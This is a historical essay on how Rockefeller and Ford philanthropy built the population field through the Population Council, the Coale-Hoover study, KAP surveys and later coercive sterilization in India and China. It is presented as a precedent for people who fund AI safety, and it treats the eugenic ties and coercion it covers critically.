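# The Population Council and Rockefeller philanthropy as a precedent for funding AI safety

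## How Rockefeller money built a population field

The Population Council is a non-profit research organization in New York. John D. Rockefeller 3rd, a grandson of the founder of Standard Oil, started it in 1952 because he thought the world's population was growing dangerously fast. Some of the experts it trained went on to advise governments on how to lower birth rates. Funders of AI safety (research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems) have reason to study the case. They too put private money into a small field because they fear a global danger, and they hope governments will act on the results. One of them, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), has commissioned studies in the history of philanthropy.

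Field-building is the deliberate funding of the people, institutions, methods and networks that a young area of research or advocacy needs in order to grow. In *How Foundations' Field-Building Helped the Reproductive Health Movement*, the sociologist Elkind (2015) lists six kinds of field-building grant: research, training, conferences, policy work, services and publicity. Foundation officers can also help build a field without making grants, by introducing people who ought to know each other, lobbying governments, agreeing with other funders on who pays for what, or lending the foundation's good name to an idea. Elkind calls the last of these "certification" and ranks it and introductions among the most important things that the Rockefeller and Ford foundations did for the population field in the 1950s and 1960s.

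### Demography before the Council

Demography is the social science that studies births, deaths and migration in human populations. Its first graduate programme in the United States, the Office of Population Research at Princeton, opened in 1936. According to the Princetoniana Museum's *Office of Population Research*, Frederick Osborn, a Princeton trustee, persuaded the university to house the programme and persuaded the Milbank Memorial Fund, a public-health charity in New York, to provide much of the initial money. Frank Notestein, a demographer on Milbank's staff, moved to Princeton to run it.

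Osborn was also a eugenicist. Eugenics was the movement to change the inherited make-up of a population by influencing who has children. *American Demographers and Global Population Policy in the Postwar World* (Merchant, 2021) finds that by the mid-1930s most American scientists who called themselves demographers wanted legal birth control as a means to eugenic ends.

During the Second World War, the Princeton demographers worked out the theory of the demographic transition. They argued that when a society modernizes, better sanitation and steadier food supplies bring down the death rate. The birth rate falls only later, once large families have stopped being an asset, so the population grows fast in between. Notestein and his colleague Kingsley Davis thought that colonial rule had left many poor countries stuck at this stage, because it had improved public health somewhat but held back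 industry. They recommended independence and development aid, and did not at first regard population growth as the problem in itself.

The Rockefeller Foundation, the family's large general-purpose charity, then became the office's main patron. Its *Annual Report 1944* (1944) records a grant of $200,000 over ten years for research and training under Notestein. The Foundation said that government war contracts had expanded the office, and that it wanted to keep up the momentum and provide a training ground for students. By its own count, its grants to Princeton eventually came to $2 million. By 1948 Notestein was arguing that population growth itself kept agrarian countries poor. Merchant thinks it likely that he was responding to social scientists around the Foundation who doubted his earlier view. The timing is consistent with this but doesn't prove it. Merchant also links the Foundation's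 patronage to the alarm that two best-selling books raised in 1948, but those books cannot explain the 1944 grant.

### Williamsburg and the founding

Rockefeller, a trustee of the Foundation, felt that it bore some responsibility for population growth because its health programmes had cut death rates in poor countries. He pressed his fellow trustees to act, and at his urging the Foundation sent a team that included Notestein to survey the Far East in 1948. The team reported a need for fertility control, education and agricultural development. The Foundation chose agriculture, which was less controversial. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, birth control was contentious in the United States, and many foreign governments regarded population plans as culturally unsuitable or even imperialistic. Rockefeller became chair of the trustees in 1952, according to the Rockefeller Foundation,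 but he still could not persuade the Foundation to change its position.

In June 1952 John D. Rockefeller 3rd invited experts to a Conference on Population Problems at Colonial Williamsburg in Virginia, co-sponsored by the National Academy of Sciences. *Between Quality and Quantity* (Ramsden 2001) counts 31 participants, among them demographers, natural scientists and birth control activists. They met for two days to discuss food, resources, contraception and cultural change, and towards the end someone introduced a resolution for a permanent council. Rockefeller wrote a memorandum listing what such a body might do. The certificate of incorporation, dated 7 November 1952, gives the purpose as "significant activities in the broad field of population", which was broad enough to cover a census course or a contraceptive trial.

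The first money was Rockefeller's own. The Philanthropy Roundtable's *Rockefeller III Births the Population Council* reports that he gave $100,000 and, soon after, another $1.25 million. Joan Dunlop, a former adviser to Rockefeller, wrote in PRB's *John D. Rockefeller 3rd, Statesman and Founder of the Population Council* (2000) that he provided $1 million within the first year. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a separate family foundation, gave almost half a million dollars for general support in 1955 and continued to make substantial grants through the 1970s. The Ford Foundation, which was not connected to the Rockefeller family, began funding the Council in 1954. It gave $600,000, then another $1.4 million later in the decade. For two decades, no institution received more Ford money than the Council.

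The Rockefeller Foundation itself was a late funder. Ramsden dates the start of its considerable funding to a $50,000 training grant in 1960. According to the Rockefeller Archive Center, the trustees committed significant sums to population only after several of the Council's programmes had succeeded. In 1963 the Foundation opened its own population programme, and the Council became a regular grantee. Merchant lists the Foundation among the Council's first funders, but the grants with known dates fit the archive's account better.

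Sources also disagree about who was the Council's first president. The Philanthropy Roundtable says it was Osborn. Elkind says Rockefeller took the presidency at the founding, and Merchant lists Osborn as the second president, from 1957 to 1959. The confusion probably arose because Osborn held senior posts for years before he became president. According to Ramsden, he was vice-president from the beginning and then executive vice-president.

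### The eugenic connection

Osborn served as secretary of the American Eugenics Society for much of the twentieth century, and Merchant notes that the Council made regular grants to the Society while he was the Council's president. Ramsden, who worked through the Council's records, reports that the money supported the Society's conferences and its journal, *Eugenics Quarterly*, and helped with a planned twin study meant to separate the effects of heredity and environment on intelligence and personality. The grants continued after Osborn stepped down. In 1965 the Council raised its budget for genetics and population to $20,000, a small sum compared with what Ford was giving the Council. Ramsden thinks the money mattered mostly for the people it drew in, such as Dudley Kirk, who directed the Council's demographic division and served as president of the Eugenics Society in the 1960s.

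Rockefeller's draft of the founding charter included a eugenic aim, that parents of above-average intelligence, personality and affection should have larger than average families. The wording came from the back cover of a eugenics periodical. Thomas Parran, a Catholic and a former surgeon general, warned him that people could take this for a Nazi master-race doctrine, and rewrote the paragraph. The final version kept a milder reference to research on the "qualitative" side of population.

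It is harder to say how far this influenced the Council's work abroad. Merchant describes the Council as Milbank's eugenic project on a global scale. Ramsden's narrower evidence is that the participants at Williamsburg decided numbers were more urgent than heredity, and that Council staff pursued their interest in heredity mainly through research on Western countries. There is still room for suspicion, because Osborn wrote in 1968 that eugenic goals had the best chance of success under another name. The grants prove a lasting tie to organized eugenics, but not that the officers who chose fellows from Asia or Latin America had eugenic aims in doing so.

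### What the grants paid for

The Council began with fellowships, paying for 69 students from 21 countries to study demography in its first five years. Most other social sciences had no such money to offer. Elkind cites a study of Ford's population work by John and Pat Caldwell, who found that many students with other interests chose population studies because funding was available. Universities then added courses to meet the demand, and the graduates staffed the next round of programmes.

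In the 1960s Ford paid for population centres at the universities of Pennsylvania, Michigan, Chicago and North Carolina, which were already strong in the relevant subjects. Each centre spanned departments so that sociologists, economists and statisticians could share it. At times half the students came from abroad, officially to learn how to run censuses and register births and deaths, which many of their governments could not yet do well. Merchant argues that these students also learned to see their countries' difficulties as population problems, to be solved by family planning (contraception and advice, in principle voluntary).

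The United Nations opened training institutes at Chembur in India in 1956, Santiago in 1957 and Cairo in 1963. The Council funded and staffed all three and supplied their teaching materials. A student in Cairo could therefore learn the American approach without leaving the region.

Some of the growth was unplanned. In the late 1950s the Rockefeller Foundation and the Council asked the Johns Hopkins School of Hygiene and Public Health to start a course for population specialists, and the Foundation paid for it. The Foundation also urged the head of the school to visit Pakistan's new family planning programme. He came back with plans for demonstration projects, which the Council helped to support, but the projects needed trained staff. Johns Hopkins asked the Foundation for more money and was refused. Ford provided it instead, and the school gained a new division with branches for demography,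 family planning administration and reproductive biology. Elkind sees a pattern in which meeting one need created the next. Having a second funder in the field also helped, because the work could continue after the Foundation refused.

The Council's other large line of work was contraceptive research. In the 1960s it funded the development of the Lippes Loop, a flexible plastic intrauterine device (IUD). The Loop cost pennies, a health worker with little training could insert it, and it prevented pregnancy indefinitely. But people came to dispute who controlled its removal. Later products of Council research include the Copper T, a hormone-free IUD; Mirena, an IUD that releases a hormone; and Norplant and Jadelle, implants that release a hormone from under the skin of the arm.

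In 1957 the Council began funding the National Committee on Maternal Health, a group with a history of controversial birth control work. The following year, according to Ramsden, Osborn told the committee's research director, Christopher Tietze, that such work should not carry the Council's name. He explained that large foundations gave to the Council partly because it had kept its standing as a scientific body that left practical applications to others. He conceded that this might sound like semantics. The Council absorbed the committee in 1967.

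### From Council fellow to policy adviser

The career of Mercedes Concepcion, a Filipina statistician, shows how the field recruited researchers. She told the *Population and Reproductive Health Oral History Project* (Concepcion 2004) that she had trained in chemistry and then biostatistics, and in 1955 joined a UN statistics centre at the University of the Philippines. A senior colleague there gave her an application for a population seminar in Bandung, Indonesia. "I didn't even know what demography was," she recalled. She looked it up, wrote the required 500 words on the importance of the population problem, and went, the only woman among twenty junior fellows. There she met officers of the Population Council and Philip Hauser, a demographer at the University of Chicago.

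Later, Kirk wrote to her centre to advertise the Council's fellowships. She sent a formal acknowledgement, and he replied that they had already met and asked whether she wanted a fellowship herself. She asked to go to Princeton, which did not then admit women to degrees, and settled on Chicago because she knew Hauser. He told her that ten months of study without a degree would count for nothing at home, so she stayed for more than two years to work on a doctorate, which she completed from Manila in 1963.

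Ford then sent Hauser, Kirk and one of its officers around Asia to find sites for new population institutes. They stopped in Manila, where the university's executive vice-president knew them from Bandung. The Population Institute opened in 1964 with Concepcion as director. Ford paid the full cost for four years, then offered four more years of support on condition that she raise a matching fund. The university also had to agree in advance to take over the institute when the grants ended. The institute continued after Ford's support ended, which makes the university's commitment relevant to anyone funding a new centre.

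In 1968 the Philippine government formed a committee, led by Concepcion, to study the population problem. The committee recommended a national family planning programme, and President Ferdinand Marcos signed a population act in 1971. Merchant writes that anyone could have predicted this outcome, and notes that foundation leaders had expected local scientists to have more influence on heads of state than Americans would. Concepcion, however, said that her dissertation stayed on the library shelves. In her account, the policy was set off by a series of newspaper articles by the journalist Juan Mercado, and then by a trip to the UN by Marcos's executive secretary, Rafael Salas. Salas came home saying that other countries were getting money for their population problems and the Philippines was missing out. He already knew Concepcion from the university, and he telephoned her.

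Both accounts can be true. The Council and Ford did not choose the timing, but they had made sure that a politician who wanted an expert could call one with an institute to support her. The institute proved more durable than the policy, for which support rose and fell with each president and with the influence of the Catholic bishops. In 2004 Concepcion described herself as "back to square one".

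### How much credit philanthropy can take

Demography would have existed without Rockefeller money, because other philanthropists and the federal government also supported it. The newspaper owner Edward Scripps paid for a population research centre in Ohio in 1922, which Kiser's *The Work of the Milbank Memorial Fund in Population Since 1928* names as the only foundation programme older than Milbank's. Besides the Princeton office, Milbank sponsored the field's American professional association and its first journal. The jobs came largely from the federal government. In the 1930s the Census Bureau, the Department of Agriculture and the New Deal relief agencies hired demographers because planners needed forecasts. After the war the subject spread to Brown, Cornell, Berkeley and other universities before the Council or Ford had put much money into it.

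India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, announced a national programme in 1951, a year before the Council existed, so the foundations did not introduce that idea either. Elites in many other countries already knew about birth control and wanted it for the poor. Elkind, following the Caldwells, still holds that many national programmes would have been very different, or would never have started, without experts from foundation-funded centres. Two countries adopted programmes between 1952 and 1959, nine more did so over the next seven years, and five followed in 1967 alone. We would expect this increase if the training worked, but the pill, the IUD and large sums from the American government arrived in the same years, and we cannot separate these causes by counting countries.

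The French-speaking countries offer a rough comparison. They mostly stayed out of the Council's programmes, and their demographers trained in France, where demographers traditionally favoured higher birth rates. Merchant reports that these countries did not take to population control the way Asian and Caribbean countries did. This suggests that training mattered, although these countries may have been unreceptive to American ideas for other reasons.

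The case for philanthropy is strongest where nobody else would pay. Federal agencies wanted forecasts for the United States, and before the 1950s there was little research on population in poor countries. The federal government also did not fund birth control abroad. President Eisenhower said in 1959 that it was not the government's proper business and left it to private philanthropy. Kennedy's administration was the first to offer help to any country that asked. For most of its first decade, the Council was therefore paying for foreign demographers and new contraceptives that its own government had declined to fund.

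## Research funded to support a claim of global danger

Within a few years of Eisenhower's refusal, the American government was spending millions of dollars on birth control abroad. Historians disagree about why. Many think the world's population was growing at a plainly dangerous rate, and that foundations and then governments responded. Merchant argues that the alarm began with businessmen and philanthropists, and that the supporting research came afterwards.

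Sharpless (1995), in *World Population Growth, Family Planning, and American Foreign Policy*, gives a version of the first account. After the Second World War, many new states in Asia attempted their first full census, and the United Nations published regular updates on population. World population had grown by about 1 percent a year in the two decades before the war, but in the 1950s it grew by 1.8 percent a year, and by more than 2 percent in the developing regions. Foundations and aid agencies feared that this growth would cancel out the benefits of their aid. The growth also surprised forecasters. In 1950 the UN projected a 1980 population of 3.3 billion, and by 1968 it had raised that projection to a much more accurate 4.5 billion.

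Merchant, in *How Foundations Got the U.S. Government Invested in International Population Control*, objects that such histories take for granted that rapid population growth is a problem. Most governments had long thought that a growing population made a country strong. She also points out that the population figures for much of the world were still guesswork.

Sharpless has the better argument about the growth itself. The National Research Council's 1986 review of the subject, *Population Growth and Economic Development*, put population growth in developing countries at 2.1 percent a year in the early 1950s and 2.55 percent in the late 1960s. Merchant's case is much stronger on the separate question of whether such growth would keep poor countries poor, because she can show who asked for the evidence and when.

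### A pamphlet and a request

Hugh Moore made his fortune from the Dixie Cup, a disposable paper cup. He took his views on population largely from Guy Irving Burch, the eugenicist who coined the phrase "population explosion". In 1954 Moore published a pamphlet called "The Population Bomb" with two other businessmen who had held high government posts. It argued that too many births caused poverty, that poverty led to communist revolution, and that this would end in nuclear war. According to Sharpless, the cover showed an atomic bomb hurling people in all directions. Moore produced a milder edition for readers abroad, and the State Department's school for diplomats assigned the pamphlet to its students.

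The pamphlet persuaded Eugene Black, the president of the World Bank, that loans to countries with fast-growing populations would be wasted. He could hardly send it to the leaders of those countries, since it was so plainly about American interests. In Merchant's account, he asked Frank Notestein, the head of Princeton's population office, for another pamphlet that made the case from the poor countries' side. Notestein replied that he could not, because he had no empirical evidence that rapid population growth prevented economic development. The populations of most rich countries had grown quickly while those countries were becoming rich. Black then arranged for the World Bank to pay the Princeton office for a study.

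Merchant takes Notestein's reply from interviews that Ansley Coale, who carried out the study, gave more than twenty years later. Coale may have misremembered the wording, but he had no obvious reason to invent a story that makes his own work look commissioned. The reply reflects fairly well on Notestein, who had argued since 1948 that population growth kept agrarian countries poor but still told a powerful patron that he could not prove it.

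### What Coale and Hoover calculated

Coale, a demographer and former student of Notestein's, wrote the study with Edgar Hoover, whom Merchant describes as a CIA economist. It appeared in 1958 as *Population Growth and Economic Development in Low Income Countries*. They chose India, which had good census data and a government willing to take part. In their simulation, Coale projected the population from 1956 to 1986 at several birth rates, and Hoover projected the economy for each.

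According to the economist E. E. Hagen's review of the book (1959), India had 384 million people in 1956 and would have 775 million by 1986 if birth rates stayed the same. If birth rates fell steadily to half their starting level, the population would grow by only 53 percent, to about 590 million. Income per consumer would rise either way, from an index of 100 to 138 with high birth rates and 195 with falling ones. The second figure is about 40 percent higher, a difference of roughly 1.1 percent a year over thirty years.

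Part of this gain came from having fewer people to share the country's income. The rest came from the model's assumptions about saving and investment. Families with fewer children would save a larger share of their income. Less of the country's investment would have to go into welfare facilities, leaving more for equipment that would soon raise output. Coale and Hoover expected about three rupees of new capital to add one rupee a year to national output. In the model, lower birth rates therefore also raised total income.

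The model also had to assume something about the extra people as workers. A simplified example, with invented numbers, shows how much hangs on this:

| | People | Total income | Income each |
|---|---|---|---|
| High birth rate | 200 | 300 | 1.5 |
| Low birth rate, if the missing 50 would have produced nothing | 150 | 300 | 2.0 |
| Low birth rate, if the missing 50 would have produced 1.5 each | 150 | 225 | 1.5 |

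Everyone is a third better off in the second row, but no one is better off in the third, because the missing people would have earned exactly what they consumed.

Merchant objects that Coale and Hoover assumed that extra people would not add enough to national income to make up for their numbers. Hagen noticed the same gap in 1959. He pointed out that a larger workforce would get somewhat more out of each unit of capital, but he did not think this would matter much. Most of the people missing by 1986 under lower fertility would have been children, so the workforce would be nearly the same size as under higher fertility. This is a good defence of the model over thirty years, but it weakens over longer periods because the children would grow up and start working.

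The study projected that India would grow richer even with high birth rates, though more slowly. It did not support the way the Population Council and Coale used it, as evidence that high fertility obstructed development. Coale wrote in 1967 that continued high fertility was "an impediment if not a total barrier" to economic and social progress.

### From projection to policy

In 1958 Eisenhower set up a committee on military aid under General William Draper. Moore immediately sent Draper a copy of the pamphlet for every member and pointed him to Coale and Hoover's book. Draper read his mandate broadly. According to Sharpless, Draper wrote a short passage on population for the final report with Moore's help, and not every member agreed with including it. In 1959 the committee recommended that the United States help countries that wanted to slow their population growth.

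The Catholic bishops opposed any such use of public money. Eisenhower was answering a question about this proposal when he refused that December, Time's *Politics* reported. He later changed his mind. By the mid-1960s he was honorary co-chairman of a Planned Parenthood group, according to Time's *The Administration*.

Eisenhower's science adviser, the chemist George Kistiakowsky, thought that religion had overruled science. After leaving the White House in 1961, he organized a study of world population at the National Academy of Sciences, the country's most prestigious scientific body. Merchant, citing letters between the Academy and Notestein, says Kistiakowsky had decided beforehand that the study would endorse Draper's recommendation. In the opening pages of its report, the National Academy of Sciences (1963) thanked the Population Council for financial support. Two of the eight panel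 members, Bernard Berelson and Warren Nelson, worked for the Council. A third was Coale, and Merchant finds that the panel did little more than repeat his results. The report urged the government to support and extend the Council's activities.

The Council paid for the report, supplied a quarter of the panel and stood to gain from the advice. The Academy disclosed the money and the affiliations, but a government that wanted to know whether Coale and Hoover were right still needed a review independent of the Council.

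Merchant calls Kennedy's April 1963 offer of family planning assistance a direct response to this report. A reporter did ask Kennedy about the Academy's recommendation, and he began his answer with the fertility research that the government already supported, according to the transcript at The American Presidency Project. But Sharpless notes that less than two years into Kennedy's term, before the Academy published its report, State Department official Richard Gardner told the UN General Assembly that the United States would support more population research and link it to development aid. The report probably gave Kennedy scientific cover for a change that his administration had already begun.

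Moore and Draper wanted more, so they took out full-page newspaper advertisements about the Coale-Hoover study and the Academy report, some addressed to the president. The claims became stronger as they spread. In June 1965 President Johnson told the United Nations that less than five dollars spent on population control was worth a hundred dollars spent on economic growth (The Saturday Evening Post, *1965*, 2015). The next year Congress allowed some of the foreign currency earned through food aid to pay for family planning. The population budget of USAID, the American foreign aid agency, rose from $10 million in 1965 to nearly $125 million in 1972.

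Merchant credits this increase largely to Moore and Draper's campaign. Sharpless gives more weight to the Cold War and to the pill and the cheap IUD, which offered officials a technical fix for a problem that had looked unsolvable. The campaigners could not have achieved the same effect by spending $125 million on condoms and foam tablets, so the new methods must have mattered.

### Surveys as proof of demand

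American money was of little use unless other governments asked for it. The Council needed to show these governments that their citizens wanted contraception, so it used KAP surveys, which asked people about their knowledge, attitudes and practices concerning contraception. By 1970 researchers had completed about 400 of these surveys in at least fifty countries.

A 1965 survey in Taiwan shows how researchers measured approval of birth control. Interviewers told women that some married couples "do something to keep from getting pregnant too often", or from having too many children, and asked whether they approved. This wording favoured a yes, because hardly anyone is in favour of having "too many" children. Interviewers also didn't specify what the couples did, and they asked about other people's behaviour, so a woman could approve without intending to use an IUD herself.

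Critics at the time also found that many of the questionnaires had been written by foreign experts who did not speak the local language, and that poorly trained interviewers read them out quickly to women who could not read. Some interviewers explained the questions and steered women towards a suitable reply. Some women said what they thought the interviewer wanted to hear, and others lied, refused or mocked the exercise. Analysts then coded the responses into standard answers, which removed most traces of these problems. Philip Hauser, the Chicago demographer who had trained Mercedes Concepcion, was one of the critics who wrote about them, so the criticism reached the centre of the field.

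The surveys also told women about contraception, and Princeton demographers worked out methods for using the answers to estimate birth and death rates in countries without proper records. But Merchant thinks the surveys' main effect on birth rates came through governments. The Council reported the share of women who approved of family planning or wanted no more children, and used it to argue for larger programmes. Berelson also drew on the surveys for a statement that called access to family planning a human right. Twelve heads of state signed it at Rockefeller's request in 1966.

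Merchant suspects that the Council's leaders meant to inflate the figures, since they expected to find little demand. This is an inference about motive, and carelessness would also explain the questionnaires. She accepts that real demand was probably higher than the Council had expected, though lower than the survey figures. Later evidence also points to substantial demand. The 1986 review cites the World Fertility Survey, an international project that found a large amount of unwanted childbearing. Birth rates fell a great deal in Mexico, Indonesia and Thailand in the 1970s as their programmes expanded.

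### How the danger claim fared

The best-known version of the alarm was also the least accurate. In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, which took its title from Moore's pamphlet and sold more than two million copies. It declared that "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death". Haspel (2026), writing the week Ehrlich died, noted that the world has since added nearly five billion people without the global famine Ehrlich forecast. Crop yields rose much faster than Ehrlich had expected, and birth rates fell further. Haspel says Ehrlich never recanted, while the historian Derek Hoff, writing in The Conversation, says Ehrlich acknowledged significant errors. Both seem to be true, since Ehrlich admitted mistakes but went on believing in the danger.

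Ehrlich's failed forecast is weak evidence against Coale and Hoover, who wrote about income and saving and did not predict mass starvation. Coale and Notestein argued publicly against blaming population growth for pollution. The American government had adopted its population policy before Ehrlich's book came out, so he did not prompt it.

From the late 1960s, Latin American economists and demographers disputed the economic claim, arguing that birth control could not replace structural change. In its 1986 review, the National Academies found little evidence that a country's saving rate depends on its population growth or age structure, which removed one of the main supports of the 1958 model. The review also noted that countries with faster population growth had not generally had slower growth in income per person. An Academy report had recognized this in 1971 but still concluded that rapid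 population growth did serious economic harm. Such comparisons cannot establish cause and effect, as the 1986 review acknowledged, but they are hard to reconcile with the claim of a "total barrier".

The review concluded that slower population growth would, on balance, help most developing countries, and it gave a rough estimate of how much. It assumed that 1 percent fewer workers would mean 0.5 percent less output, so output per person would rise by about 0.5 percent. If population growth slowed by one percentage point a year, income per person would be 16 percent higher after thirty years. Coale and Hoover had estimated a 40 percent gain for India, from projections whose growth rates differed by about 0.9 points a year on average. Part of the gap arises because the review's simple estimate ignores the fifteen years or so before a fall in births affects the size of the workforce. Even so,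 16 percent over a generation is a modest gain from addressing a problem that Johnson's government had ranked second only to peace. The review noted that rural incomes in China rose by 15 percent *a year* between 1979 and 1984, mostly because of farm reforms.

The best current defence of the old view keeps its claim about age structure but not its claim about saving. When births fall, a country has more workers per child for several decades, as in the second row of the example above. Economists call this a demographic dividend. Parents can also spend more on each child's health and schooling, which the 1986 review accepted as a likely benefit. The review described tropical Africa as especially vulnerable to rapid growth because its markets and institutions were weaker. Hoff adds that, according to some research, slower population growth contributed to China's boom.

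In *Swimming?*, the development economist Pritchett (2008) doubts that population can be a primary cause of economic growth. He observes that similar shifts in age structure came with a boom in East Asia and with very little growth elsewhere, and that growth speeds up and slows down abruptly while populations change slowly. His evidence counts against the idea that lower birth rates are enough to make a country rich, but it is compatible with a dividend that countries get only if they have jobs for the extra workers.

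The 1986 review supported voluntary family planning whatever the size of the economic effect, because people who use it benefit from having the number of children they want. It found drastic legal or financial restrictions on childbearing much harder to justify, since they would impose large losses on individuals for a social benefit that nobody could measure well. By then, several governments had gone beyond voluntary programmes.

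## From voluntary family planning to coercion

*Sterilizations and immunization in India* (Pelras and Renk 2021) describes how the Indian government, hoping to lower the birth rate, opened family planning clinics in the 1950s and waited for people to come. Few did, so health workers went out to explain contraception and hand out condoms and diaphragms. In the mid-1960s the central government began to set each state a target for sterilizations and IUD insertions. It paid people who accepted either procedure, as well as the "motivators" who brought them in. During the Emergency of 1975–77, a period of rule by decree, officials added penalties and sometimes used force.

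A clinic gives people a choice they did not have before, and persuasion gives them reasons to take it. A payment makes one choice more attractive. A penalty takes something away from people who refuse, and force removes the chance to refuse. Staff targets are harder to classify because they don't change what patients are officially offered. But a health worker who will lose pay if she misses her target has a reason to mislead or bully people, even if nobody orders her to.

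By one common test, a proposal is coercive if people who refuse it end up worse off than if nobody had approached them. A payment is therefore an offer, while the threat of losing a job or a home is coercive. Paying a man to be sterilized during a famine is not coercive by this test, because if he refuses he is exactly as hungry as he was before. It still looks wrong, because the operation is usually permanent, he will spend the money within weeks, and the government could have fed him without asking for anything in return. India was in fact paying for sterilizations when drought brought famine conditions to the state of Bihar in 1966 and 1967.

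Whether paying a man to be sterilized is coercive depends largely on what other help he can get. If the state owes its citizens food in a famine and gives it only to those who agree to surgery, it is penalizing refusal, whatever it calls the payment. If everyone gets relief and the fee covers a few days' lost wages, it may simply let a poor man have an operation he already wanted.

### A device that the clinic controls

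A woman who freely agrees to have an IUD may later want it out. She can stop taking the pill by herself, but she generally needs a willing clinician to remove an IUD. Merchant reports that feminist scholars call such devices "imposable" for this reason. The Population Council officially backed only voluntary programmes, and it promoted the IUD as a help to couples who wanted small families. Yet one participant at a Council conference remarked that once the device was in, the patient "cannot change her mind", and hoped she would forget it was there. Critics cite this remark because the speaker treated a threat to the woman's consent as an advantage.

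Other people in the field spoke in similar terms. The Council held its first conference on IUDs in New York in 1962, with about 40 physicians from eleven countries, according to the historian Pieper Mooney. *Intra-Uterine Contraceptive Devices*, the proceedings edited by Tietze and Lewit, includes much of the discussion. Alan Guttmacher, the chairman, complained that existing methods were "birth control for the individual, not birth control for a nation". He did not want doctors to have to take elaborate medical histories, because this would slow use in large populations. J. Robert Willson, a professor of obstetrics, said that "perhaps the individual patient is expendable in the general scheme of things", particularly if she caught an infection that left her sterile but did not kill her. He added that he had never said such things out loud before. The next speaker, the medical director of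 Planned Parenthood, said she was thrilled to hear a clinician talk in terms of public health.

The doctors at this conference took devices out on request, and they reported removals because of cramps, bleeding, fear of cancer and husbands' objections. Tietze's proposed standards for clinical studies included a count of women who had the device removed in order to conceive. One Chicago doctor, worried about a lawsuit, went to Wisconsin to fetch a patient so that he could remove her device. V. N. Shirodkar, a gynaecologist from Bombay, planned to ask Nehru to give doctors who performed sterilizations ten years' protection from prosecution.

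Guttmacher later told Time that the IUD "may not be good enough for your wife" but could still suit a public-health programme in a developing country. He meant its failure rate, around 3 percent in the first year, and many poor women had no better method. His remark is therefore less damning than that of Willson, who accepted serious injury to patients for the sake of lower population growth. An IUD programme is voluntary only if a woman can get the device removed as easily as she got it inserted, and a clinic with a target has little reason to remove it.

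### Berelson's review

By the late 1960s some experts doubted that voluntary programmes could slow population growth enough. Kingsley Davis, a demographer who had worked on transition theory at Princeton, pointed out in 1967 that family planning helps couples have the number of children they want, which may still be a large number. Others proposed much harsher measures. Bernard Berelson, by then the Council's president, reviewed 29 proposals in "Beyond Family Planning" (1969). They included tradable licences to have children, a sterilizing agent in the water supply, and compulsory sterilization for men with three or more living children, which India's minister of state for family planning had advocated.

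Berelson judged the proposals by whether the technology existed, whether governments could administer and afford them, and whether they were politically possible, ethical and likely to work. He expected involuntary control to be effective but rated it low on ethics, politics and administration. He was also doubtful about large incentive schemes and tax penalties. He supported extending voluntary contraception, including through maternity care, together with more education about population and more research. He thought family planning programmes compared well with the alternatives.

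That March, Frederick Jaffe of Planned Parenthood sent Berelson a table of measures proposed for the United States. *Memorandum to Bernard Berelson* (Jaffe, 1969) separated measures that would affect everyone from those whose effect would depend on a person's social and economic position. Berelson's criteria do not show this difference, although a fine that a rich family can ignore may leave a poor family with no real choice.

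Berelson clearly rejected compulsion. But he treated ethics as one consideration among several, so an official who thought the danger grave enough to outweigh the ethical objections, and who had the staff to solve the practical problems, could follow his reasoning and still choose compulsion.

### The Emergency

Indira Gandhi, India's prime minister, declared a state of emergency in June 1975. Her government jailed opponents and censored the press. Her son Sanjay, who held no official post, pressed the states to sterilize more people. In April 1976 the health ministry announced that states could pass compulsory sterilization laws if they thought it necessary.

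A commission of inquiry under Justice J. C. Shah later collected the figures, which appear in India's Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025). In the financial year 1975–76 the states carried out 2.6 million sterilizations, slightly more than their target. The next year they carried out 8.1 million, nearly twice an already much higher target. Some states went far beyond that:

| 1976–77 | Target | Sterilizations | Ratio |
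|---|---|---|---|
| All India | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 | 1.9 |
| Delhi | 29,000 | 138,517 | 4.8 |
| Haryana | 52,000 | 222,000 | 4.3 |
| Madhya Pradesh | 267,500 | 1,001,000 | 3.7 |
| Kerala | 222,500 | 206,600 | 0.9 |

About three-quarters of the people sterilized in this campaign were men, since a vasectomy is quicker and safer than the operation for women. According to Pelras and Renk, the states kept the existing system of targets, but politicians put far more pressure on public employees, down to village schoolteachers, to find people to sterilize. Quartz's *Indira Gandhi's chilling press releases from 1976* reproduces an office order with sterilization targets for the last two weeks of April. Under its rules, some municipal employees could get staff housing only if they produced a sterilization certificate. A press note from the same week threatened "very drastic action" against anyone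 who obstructed the programme's workers.

The Shah Commission received reports of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilization, and 548 complaints that officials had sterilized unmarried people. The true numbers may be higher, because some cases may not have reached the commission. In 2025 a member of parliament asked whether government records distinguish voluntary from coercive sterilizations. The ministry's reply did not separate the two, so the official totals do not show how many of the 8.1 million people sterilized had a real choice.

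Voters removed Gandhi's party from power in 1977. The campaign also seems to have put people off other kinds of medicine. Pelras and Renk compared children of the same mother born before and after the Emergency, and measured coercion by the number of sterilizations above a state's target. An increase of one standard deviation in that measure was associated with a 17 percent fall in a later child's chance of having received any vaccine. They think distrust is the most likely reason, though they could not measure it directly. The family planning programme suffered too. Gulhati, a World Bank economist, called the Emergency "a major setback" for it in *India's Population Policy*.

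China used coercion for much longer. From about 1980 until 2015 the government limited many couples to one child, and local officials enforced this with fines, compulsory IUDs, sterilizations and abortions. The state also deliberately made it hard for women to change their minds. According to Sizzltek wiki's *Intrauterine device*, China used IUDs modified so that removing them usually required surgery, and parents who did not comply could find their children shut out of public schools.

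### How far the Council was responsible

The Council's responsibility looks smallest when judged by direct funding. Indian governments set the targets and ran the sterilization camps, and they relied mainly on vasectomy, which did not come out of the Council's research. But the Council did pay to develop the Lippes Loop, and India introduced the IUD in the same period that it adopted targets and payments. This ties the Council more closely to the pressure of the 1960s than to that of 1976.

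The Council also advised India, which had asked for its help with family planning in the 1950s. Sheldon Segal, who headed the Council's medical division, developed a model for women's clinics there in the 1960s. Advising a government on clinics gives an organization some knowledge of what officials are planning and some standing to object, though it does not make the organization responsible for later compulsion.

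The Council's strongest link to the Emergency is the economic argument for reducing births. Pelras and Renk describe the Coale-Hoover study, which the Council promoted, as very influential among Indian policy makers. A government that thinks every extra birth makes the whole country poorer has a reason to overrule parents. The study did not recommend force, however, and Indian economists had blamed poverty on overpopulation before it appeared.

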